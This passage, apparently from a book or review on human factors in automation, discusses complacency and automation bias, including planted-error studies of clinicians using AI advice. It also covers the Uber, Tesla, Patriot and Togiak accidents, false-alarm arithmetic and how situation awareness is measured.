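In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to experimenters' method of judging complacency by counting missed failures, because even a sensible monitor misses some. They argued that a person is complacent only if he looks at the automated task less often than an optimal monitor would. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out the optimal rate and then record where people look.

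In the 1993 experiment, a gauge failure stayed visible for 10 seconds. Suppose a participant glances at all four gauges at regular intervals and notices any fault that is showing. She catches every failure if she looks every 10 seconds, but at longer intervals she catches only those that begin in the 10 seconds before a glance.

| Interval between glances | Glances in ten minutes | Failures caught |
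|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 100% |
| 12 seconds | 50 | 83% |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 50% |
| 30 seconds | 20 | 33% |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 17% |

Suppose also that she will lose the tracking target if she looks away more than once every 20 seconds. She can then expect to catch at most half the failures, so missing one of two doesn't show that she is complacent. A colleague who looks only once a minute is complacent, even if he happens to be looking during both failures.

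Whether the gauges are worth watching also depends on how the effort of a glance compares with the harm of missing a failure, as it does when checking a pasteuriser. With two failures in ten minutes, a fault is showing for 20 seconds out of 600, so one glance in 30 finds something. With seven failures, it is about one glance in nine. If missing a failure is as bad as having to make 20 glances, watching the gauges is worthwhile when the program is unreliable but not when it is reliable. The experiment did not set how bad a missed failure was relative to a glance. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks and also to catch whatever the program missed, so a participant who seldom looked at the gauges could say that he was following instructions.

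Their own data give good reason to doubt this, however. The variable-reliability group had the same instructions and, on average, the same number of failures to catch. They caught more than twice as many, and their tracking and fuel management were no worse. The constant-reliability group could apparently have monitored much better without doing measurably worse on the other tasks. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small decline on those tasks, but any such decline would have to be weighed against a difference of some 50 percentage points in detection.

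Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson set out to define the optimum in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in this type of simulation, and the way with the lowest penalty was the same whatever the program's reliability. This also holds in the example above as long as missing a failure is worse than making 30 glances, because the best interval is then 10 seconds for either program. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. But their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it. The evidence of poor monitoring therefore holds up against the objection better than the claim that complacency caused it.

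### Recording what people check

A fault diagnosis is easier to study than a bank of gauges because an experimenter can list the readings needed to confirm it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had twenty-four participants run a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The computer logged which readings participants called up before accepting each diagnosis, and the researchers compared these with the readings required to verify it.

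Participants generally checked too little. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least, but some people who checked too little did not make that error. This supports a link between incomplete checking and commission errors, though a loose one. The comparison answers only half of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because it establishes what a complete check would have been but does not show that one was worth the time in every case.

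The experiment also tested a form of training. Half the participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during practice, while the other half were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the readings. With 24 people and so few wrong diagnoses, the study is a weak test of whether such training also prevents commission errors. The result is still more encouraging than that of Skitka's instruction to verify, which gave people no experience of why they should. Trainers who use this method have to keep the failures rare, or they may teach people to distrust an aid that is usually right.

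### Tempe, Williston and the Patriot batteries

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental automated system was driving, and Uber employed a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

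The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

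The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's management among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. Its managers could review video of the operators, but rarely did. They also had no adequate way of dealing with complacency. The previous 25 years of research had made complacency predictable in a job that consisted of watching a car drive the same streets. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

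On 7 May 2016, at Williston, Florida, a driver died when his Tesla Model S drove under a lorry that was turning across the highway. The car's Autopilot system was controlling its steering and speed. According to the NTSB's 2017 report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck*, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The Tesla's driver and the lorry driver could both see far enough to have prevented the crash, but neither the Tesla's driver nor its automation braked.

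The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on Autopilot. It said Tesla's design had contributed to that overreliance. Drivers could engage Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic, for which it was not designed, and the system monitored their attention by measuring the force of their hands on the wheel, which indicates little about where they are looking. Tesla's manual told drivers to stay attentive. This instruction resembles Skitka's "Verify" message, and there is little reason to expect it to work better on a motorway than that message did in her laboratory.

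The operator and the driver in these two crashes were both checking the road too little under the expected-cost rule, because a glance takes almost no effort and missing an obstacle can kill someone.

It is harder to judge the American soldiers who operated Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In *The Human Side of Automation*, an analysis for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) attributed the friendly-fire engagements in the war to such misclassifications.

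The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft had not answered the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Firing was a commission error, but it shows automation bias only if the crew had better evidence available and relied on the system's classification instead. They also faced a risk that the Tesla driver did not, because holding fire could have killed them if the track had been a missile.

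Returning the job to people would not have been simple either. Hawley and colleagues point out that the Patriot also intercepted real ballistic missiles in its automatic mode, with operators only monitoring, and that threats now approach too fast for crews to manage without automation. They attribute much of the difficulty to the Army, which in their view did not properly understand what supervising such a system involves, how equipment should support it or how to train people for it. Putting a crew in front of an automatic weapon without settling those questions is a management decision. The crew had no part in that decision or in the design of the classification software.

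### Professionals given wrong AI advice

Wilson and colleagues doubt that findings about pilots apply to reviewers, and the same doubt applies to doctors who use an AI diagnostic aid, since they do not take over a moving vehicle. Direct tests on doctors are therefore more useful than analogies. Researchers run these tests by planting errors in the AI's advice, much as Skitka did.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Experience offered some protection against wrong suggestions, but not much. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent for inexperienced readers.

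An experiment that only compares people given right advice with people given wrong advice cannot separate the benefit of the right advice from the harm of the wrong advice. It also needs to measure how people perform unaided. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a study of 457 hospital clinicians who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding a visual explanation of the model's reasoning did not significantly reduce the harm.

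Chatbots have since given clinicians fluent advice on almost any case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

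If the whole difference arose in the three flawed cases, it amounts to about 28 points in each. The trial had no group working without AI, so some of this difference reflects the absence of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Still, 20 hours of instruction did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result depends more on how the physicians responded to a confident wrong answer than on ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed.

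Emely Rosbach and colleagues measured the harm more directly in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice, so the researchers could see when someone abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. This happened in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. As in Skitka's simulator, people were more accurate overall with the aid than without it.

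## False alarms and the neglect of useful automation

People also neglect automation that would help them, either by switching it off or by ignoring it. This is called disuse, and false alarms are a common cause. After repeated false alarms, people may respond to the alarm slowly or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

### Thresholds and base rates

An alarm compares a measurement with a threshold. Suppose a sensor measures a pump's vibration, because a failing bearing makes the pump shake more. Some healthy pumps shake as much as a failing one. An alarm that sounds is a hit if the bearing is failing and a false alarm if it is not. An alarm that stays silent is a miss if the bearing is failing and a correct rejection if it is not.

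Signal detection theory describes such a device by its sensitivity and its threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average healthy reading and the average failing one, measured in standard deviations. It depends on the quality of the sensor and its software. The designer chooses the threshold. For a given sensitivity, any threshold that catches more failing bearings also produces more false alarms.

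Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 bearings checked is failing, and that an alarm sounds for 99 per cent of failing bearings and 5 per cent of healthy ones. In 100,000 checks, the alarm sounds for 99 of the 100 failing bearings and 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy ones. Only 99 of its 5,094 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are therefore true. This proportion, called the positive predictive value, is low even though the detector is good, because healthy bearings outnumber failing ones by 999 to 1.

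The table shows what happens when the designer moves the threshold, assuming that both sets of readings follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average healthy reading | Failing bearings caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | almost 100 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 1.64 (the example above) | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
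| 2.5 | 93 | 620 | 13% |
| 3.0 | 83 | 135 | 38% |

Designers of safety systems usually set the alarm threshold low because they regard a missed hazard as worse than a false alarm. Uber made the opposite choice when it programmed its test car to delay hard braking.

An operator who knows that 98 per cent of alarms are false still has reason to attend to them. Each alarm raises the probability of a failing bearing from 0.1 to 1.9 per cent, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 95,000. If responding prevents the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the loss is more than about 51 times the cost of the response. Suppose an undetected failure costs £50,000. Sending someone to look costs £100 and avoids an average loss of £970, so the operator should do it every time. Stopping the plant costs £5,000, so an alarm alone does not justify it.

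Few people work this out without help. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes an experiment in which Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to calculate how likely a disease was after a positive test. The physicians were right in 10 per cent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 per cent when given counts of people, like the counts of bearings above.

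Operators can also learn an alarm's value from experience, but only imperfectly. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) found that students adjusted only partly to how informative a warning was, and kept responding to worthless warnings until the experiment ended. Other people match probabilities, responding to about 70 per cent of alarms when 70 per cent are true. If they have no other information, this makes them right 58 per cent of the time. Responding to every alarm would make them right 70 per cent of the time, and is the better policy if ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one.

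### Compliance and reliance

Meyer suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. Compliance is acting as if there is a hazard when the alarm sounds. Reliance, a term Meyer uses more narrowly than Lee and See do, is acting as if there is no hazard while the alarm is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make the alarm less informative when it sounds, and misses should reduce reliance because they make its silence less informative.

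Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat the two separately. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right in 60 per cent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

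| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in detecting failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to failures, in seconds | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Response time when the aid correctly announced the failure | n/a | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

As expected, students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid, but their tracking suffered because they were also watching the gauge. Students whose aid gave false alarms responded slowly to true alarms, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked poorly before any alarm sounded, even though they had no need to watch the gauge then, since their aid never missed a failure.

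The experiment's design may partly explain the result. The aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and the aid with misses in only 8. A student who expects an alarm nine times in ten has good reason to read a difficult gauge in advance, which is preparation rather than a loss of reliance. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that the students decided more slowly, not faster. They also suggested that frequent sounds are distracting, and that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole device. With about eight students in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

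Other experiments, using aids that were right between 55 and 100 per cent of the time, also found that both kinds of error reduced compliance and reliance, though false alarms had more effect on compliance and misses on reliance. It is less clear that false alarms are worse overall. Schuler reports that student pilots in a 2007 study by Wickens and Angela Colcombe performed better with an aid that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. Designers can therefore expect false alarms to affect more than people's response to the alarm, but they cannot assume that accepting more misses to reduce false alarms will help.

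### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Wickens and Stephen Dixon used 35 comparisons from earlier experiments to estimate how reliable a diagnostic aid has to be before people do better with it than without it. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with 2 and −2 for a few stronger effects. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 77), below which an aid was more likely to do harm than good.

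The evidence for a general threshold is thin, although later writers often quote the 70 per cent as a minimum standard. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, with an interval from 39 to 72. Only 2 of the 12 studies contained any condition in which people did worse with the aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues would have had no crossing point to estimate.

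Whether an imperfect aid helps also depends on the task. In the same data, an aid with 67 per cent reliability improved performance by about three standard deviations in an artificial visual search but made almost no difference to certified air traffic controllers. The threshold must also depend on how well people do without the aid. An aid that is right 65 per cent of the time may help someone who would be right 55 per cent of the time alone, but hinder someone who would be right 90 per cent of the time.

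The percentage of correct responses is also a poor measure of an alarm for rare hazards. The pump alarm is right in 95 per cent of checks, far above either threshold, although 98 per cent of its alarms are false. If its wire were cut, it would detect nothing and still be right in 99.9 per cent of checks. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they evaluated a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The program comfortably passed their 65 per cent criterion when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored as a correct response, and failed when they counted none of those pairs. Controllers generally thought it produced too many false or nuisance alerts, and an overall percentage could not show whether they were right.

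### Silenced terrain warnings

On 2 October 2016 a Cessna 208B on a scheduled flight to Togiak, Alaska, struck a mountain ridge, killing both pilots and their only passenger. The plane had a system that warns pilots when terrain ahead is within 700 feet of the plane's altitude. The operator, Hageland Aviation, allowed its pilots to fly as low as 500 feet above the ground when navigating by sight, so the system could sound throughout a normal flight. Such warnings are nuisance alarms, meaning they are accurate but give no new information to pilots who can already see the terrain.

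According to NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153* (2018), the aircraft cruised between 500 and 700 feet above the ground. In a simulation of the flight, the terrain warning system gave continuous alerts most of the way. Investigators concluded that the crew had probably switched the alerts off for most or all of the flight. In its last four minutes, the aircraft climbed towards a ridge, and it had probably entered cloud by the time it hit. Frantz (2018), in *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, adds that the company's pilots routinely silenced the alerts when flying low and that the company gave them no formal guidance on doing so.

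Silencing the alerts was a reasonable response to low flying in clear weather. It became an error when visibility fell, because the same alert was much more likely to signal a danger the pilots had not seen. This is a failure of what Lee and See call temporal specificity. The switch made the error easier to make because a pilot who has silenced the alerts has to remember that they are off, instead of being able to reconsider at each new alert. The NTSB recommended changing the technical standard so that silenced alerts would not stay off indefinitely.

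Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* lists four crashes into terrain in Alaska, besides the one at Togiak, in which the warnings were switched off. In Nepal, a Twin Otter flew into a ridge, killing all 22 people on board, after the captain had disabled its terrain warnings because of false alerts. Lacagnina's *Silenced for Crying Wolf* (2024) reports the investigators' view that the system might have given two minutes' warning. Accident reports leave out flights on which pilots silenced the warnings and landed safely, so they cannot show how much the practice raises the risk.

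Under the expected-cost rule, ignoring an alarm is a sound adaptation when the expected loss from ignoring it, given everything else the operator can see, is smaller than the loss from responding. It is an error when an easy check would have resolved the doubt, or when the operator keeps ignoring alarms out of habit after the conditions that justified doing so have changed.

### Drivers who switch assistance off

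Alarms are not the only reason drivers leave automation unused. In 2022 Stiegemeier and colleagues reported why drivers do not use adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Some said they did not need the help or could keep in lane well themselves. Others said the systems worked badly, annoyed them or distracted them from driving. Lane-keeping systems can also pull the steering wheel against the driver's intentions.

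Better sensors might persuade drivers who find the systems unreliable. They would do less to persuade those who are confident in their own driving, like the pasteuriser operators who preferred manual control. Whether these confident drivers are making a mistake depends on the feature and on how well they drive, which we can't tell from their stated reasons. Automatic emergency braking stays inactive until a crash is imminent, so a driver gains little by switching it off unless it often brakes unnecessarily.

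People can underuse a good aid even when it does not annoy them. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid for a simple detection task. The aid had a d′ of 3, not far below the pump alarm's, and displayed a confidence rating with each judgement. People using the aid still performed poorly compared with what the combination could have achieved, and pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people and the aid did.

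### Graded alarms and access to raw data

A graded alarm has several levels, depending on how likely the hazard is. The pump alarm could give a caution at a threshold of 1.64 and a warning at 3.0. In 100,000 checks there would be 218 warnings, of which 38 per cent would be true. The operator could reasonably stop all other work to respond to them. The remaining 4,876 alarms would be cautions, and only about 1 in 300 of these would be true. Grading saves much work, but 16 of the 100 failing bearings would now produce only a caution, which operators may learn to ignore.

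Experiments give graded alarms modest support. Schuler describes a 1988 study by Robert Sorkin and colleagues that compared four-level alarms with on–off alarms. The graded alarms helped only when the participants' tracking task was difficult. The study had about 8,000 trials but only six participants. In 2017 Fletcher and colleagues tested a graded alarm on a simulated radar task of identifying enemy submarines. The alarm changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects.

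Telling people how accurate an alarm is may help if they receive the right figure. Participants who were told the positive predictive value of a combat identification aid relied on it more appropriately than those who did not know it. By contrast, Bagheri and Jamieson gave people an aid's hit rate and found no improvement. The tasks differed, so the comparison is not clean, but the results fit the arithmetic of the pump alarm, since an operator who knows only its 99 per cent hit rate cannot tell what to do when it sounds.

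The evidence is stronger for giving people access to the raw data behind an alarm so they can check it. In 2014 Manzey and colleagues published four experiments with a simulated chemical plant in which between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true. Participants who could not check the alarms ignored many of them when few were true. Participants who could check ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. When the experimenters made the participants' other task more demanding, people began ignoring alarms again.

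Checking also takes time, as the slow responses in Dixon's experiment suggest, so it works better in a plant where a fault develops over minutes than in a car about to crash. It is possible only while the raw data remain available. For the pilots approaching Togiak, the raw data were the view through the windscreen, which they probably lost in cloud shortly before reaching the ridge.

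## Losing awareness of the situation and of the machine's mode

The crew approaching Togiak probably did not know in their last moments how close the ridge was. Researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. They worry that someone supervising a machine may understand less of what is happening than someone doing the job by hand, even when the supervisor has every reading in view. The supervisor may also misunderstand the machine itself, because most automation has several modes and behaves differently in each, so the supervisor has to know which one is active.

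### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Most researchers use the definition of situation awareness that the American engineer Mica Endsley proposed in 1988 and repeated in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 talk in London. It has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next.

Suppose a driver is in the middle lane of a British motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), supervising a system that steers and controls the speed. In the lane to her left, a van is 50 metres ahead of her and doing 25 metres per second. A tanker is 60 metres ahead of the van and doing 20. A motorcyclist is coming up on her right.

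- Perception: she has noticed the van, the tanker and the motorcyclist.
- Comprehension: she realises that the van is catching the tanker and will soon have to brake or pull out.
- Projection: the van will reach the tanker in 12 seconds, and she will reach the van in 10. She therefore expects the van to pull out in front of her, perhaps while the motorcyclist is blocking the lane to her right.

A driver with all three levels of awareness eases off the accelerator now. If the car's cruise control responds only to vehicles in its own lane, the car may do nothing until the van crosses the line. A driver looking at her phone fails at the first level, and one who sees both vehicles but misses the difference in their speeds fails at the second. Endsley separates awareness from the decision that follows, since a driver can foresee the van's move and still decide not to let it in.

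### How researchers measure it

The best-known measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about what was happening. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) give an example in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Tristan Endsley, not Mica). Thirty-one people spent 24 minutes on simulated piloting tasks much like those in the 1993 complacency experiment. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time the participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. A perception question might ask whether a fuel pump was on. A comprehension question might ask whether the level in a tank was rising, which depends on all the pumps connected to it.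 A projection question might ask whether the tank would fall below its limit within 30 seconds. Someone who guessed every answer would get nine right on average.

Freeze probes have two drawbacks. They test memory, so an operator who can't recall a fuel level gets no credit for knowing which gauge to look at. They also require pausing the task, which is impossible in a real aircraft. Francis Durso's Situation Present Assessment Method addresses both problems by asking the question while the task continues and the displays stay visible. It measures how quickly the operator answers after saying he is ready. A fast answer suggests that he either knew the answer or knew where to look. But the question gives him extra work, and it may remind him of something he had forgotten to check.

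Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier than either method but less informative, because people can't take into account what they have failed to notice. Smith and colleagues tried to avoid questions altogether by predicting the freeze-probe scores from six sensors that recorded signals such as brain activity, eye movements and heartbeat. On data not used to build the model, the sensors accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in total scores, 26 per cent in projection, 14 per cent in perception and none in comprehension. The comprehension result is disappointing for monitoring supervisors this way, because the classic experiment on automation found the damage in comprehension.

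### Endsley and Kiris's experiment

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a car navigation task in which they had to choose between options. One group chose without help. The other groups used an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. Depending on the group, the system recommended an option, acted on its own choice if the participant agreed, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or decided alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to choose unaided. Endsley and Kiris measured how long these decisions took and how much participants knew about the situation.

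After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had made their own choices throughout. Those who had kept some control were less affected. Comprehension scores were lower with automation, but perception scores were not, and low awareness was associated with slow decisions. A direct test of Bainbridge's conclusion would have supervisors and manual operators face the same failure. This experiment comes close to that, and its result supports her. However, the result concerns a delay in deciding, in a task that involved no steering.

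People who have been supervising automation are worse at detecting its failure and taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley has proposed three ways supervising could reduce their awareness.

Vigilance can lapse. The supervisor stops looking at the readings, as many participants did in the complacency experiments, and so misses basic facts.

Automation may remove or hide signals that a person working by hand would receive. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine, so the pilot did not notice the problem. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. A pilot flying by hand would have noticed having to turn the controls further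 and further to keep the aircraft straight.

The supervisor can start to process information passively. He accepts or rejects the machine's decisions without having to work out the options himself. He may read the same numbers as before, but he no longer needs to put them together. Similarly, in memory studies, people remember words better when they have to produce them than when they only read them.

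Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause in their experiment. Changed feedback was a poor explanation because the displays were essentially the same whether or not the system was deciding. A lapse in vigilance should have impaired perception too, but perception did not suffer. They reached their conclusion by elimination, since the experiment did not vary passivity separately from the other differences between choosing and watching. The unaided group had also just been practising the decisions that everyone had to make after the failure, so some of the delay may have been due to a lack of warm-up, though that would not explain the lower comprehension scores.

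Lapses in monitoring can contribute to accidents. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 of the 163 people on board. Endsley attributes the crew's loss of awareness partly to a lapse in monitoring while they were busy with other tasks, and partly to the design of the cockpit displays. After accepting a late change of runway, the crew entered "R" into the flight management computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards their course while continuing to descend. Their map display showed the route across the ground clearly, but not the vertical path or the mountains. They knew their altitude, but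 nothing suggests they knew how close they were to the terrain.

### Supervisors who know more

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes a later experiment in which awareness and recovery from automation failures followed different patterns. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving across a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at the centre, with ten different divisions of the work between student and computer. In some trials the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In others the simulation froze three times for questions. Students had higher awareness when the computer chose which option to pursue. Recovery was worse when the computer had been carrying out the actions, and Endsley reports that it was slowest when students had lined up tasks in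 advance for the computer to work through.

Automating a decision therefore lowered awareness in the navigation task but raised it in this one. Workload may explain the difference. The boxes kept coming and nobody could eliminate them all, so students who didn't have to choose had more time to look at the screen. The experiment also suggests that people can know more about the situation without recovering faster, because recovery takes practised action as well as knowledge.

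Driving studies offer more evidence that automation can help. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments that compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, or with systems that handle both speed and steering. It pools the workload results but describes the awareness studies one by one, because their measures were too different to average. The table lists the main awareness studies.

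| What the drivers had to do | Automated functions | Result by hand | Result with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer freeze-probe questions (18 drivers) | Speed | 68% correct | 83% correct |
| The same, in a follow-up (20 drivers) | Speed | 52% correct | 77% correct |
| Spot pedestrians starting to walk into the road (56 drivers) | Speed | 31.3 of 56 | 33.6 of 56 |
| Remember at least one of four traffic signs | Speed | 14 of 15 drivers | 10 of 15 drivers |
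| Look for barrels, cones and other targets from a military convoy (12 drivers) | Speed and steering | 39% found | 47% found |
| Notice sheep and police cars at the roadside while doing another visual task (6 drivers) | Speed and steering | 77% noticed | 63% noticed |

Most of these groups are too small for any single row to be strong evidence. Across the studies, though, De Winter and colleagues found that automation could improve drivers' awareness when they had instructions or another reason to watch their surroundings, and reduced it when they were busy with something else. The drivers in the convoy had instructions to look for targets, and they could look harder once they no longer had to steer.

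In pooled data, drivers rated their workload, on scales from 0 to 100, at 43.5 when driving by hand, 38.6 with cruise control and 22.7 when the car also steered. With cruise control and automated steering together, they completed 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car display as when they drove by hand. These results suggest that automation can free capacity, which a driver supervising the automation could use to keep track of the van and the tanker or to watch a film.

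Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with Level 2 systems, where the driver must keep watching the road. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome with Level 2 automation, compared with manual driving | Size of difference | 95% confidence interval |
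|---|---|---|
| Looking away from what matters for driving | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Doing other things, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Doing other things, simulators only (3 samples) | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Doing other things, real roads only (7 samples) | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |
| Mental workload | 0.04 less | 0.15 less to 0.08 more |

The result for where drivers look is the firmest. It did not differ reliably between simulators and real roads, and a test found no publication bias, which is journals' tendency to print positive findings and leave out the rest. The result for side tasks rests largely on three simulator samples, and the same test did find bias there. Vasta and Biondi pooled no measure of awareness itself, so it is still unclear how much less these drivers knew. A half-second glance at the dashboard matters little, but a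 car moving at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres during a two-second glance.

Their workload result seems to contradict the earlier review, partly because de Winter and colleagues included systems that let the driver stop watching the road, and their pooled questionnaire data covered only drivers' own ratings. Vasta and Biondi also included reaction times and physiological measures. Drivers in their studies rated Level 2 driving as less work than manual driving when they had a side task in both conditions, but not when they had none. A Level 2 driver who monitors properly may have less spare capacity than the older figures suggest.

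### Is situation awareness more than a label?

John Flach pointed out in 1995 that accident investigators reason in a circle when they infer from a crew's wrong response that the crew had lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the response. An investigator can always give this explanation when a crew responds wrongly.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened the criticism in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). Their main example was complacency, but the argument applies equally to situation awareness. They objected that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also thought that nobody could prove the concepts wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for.

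This criticism also applies to a figure in Endsley's talk. She cites a review in which situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88 per cent of major airlines' human-error accidents between 1989 and 1992. The crews had not been questioned during the flights, so the reviewers, who already knew the outcome, had to infer what the crews knew from accounts of what they did.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the critics in 2008. They argued that situation awareness concerns a world with a true state, so an experimenter can judge whether a person's account of that state is right. They also distinguished situation awareness from attention, memory, workload, decision-making and performance. The distinction matters in practice because a driver who does not realise that the van is catching the tanker needs different help from one who realises it and chooses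 badly.

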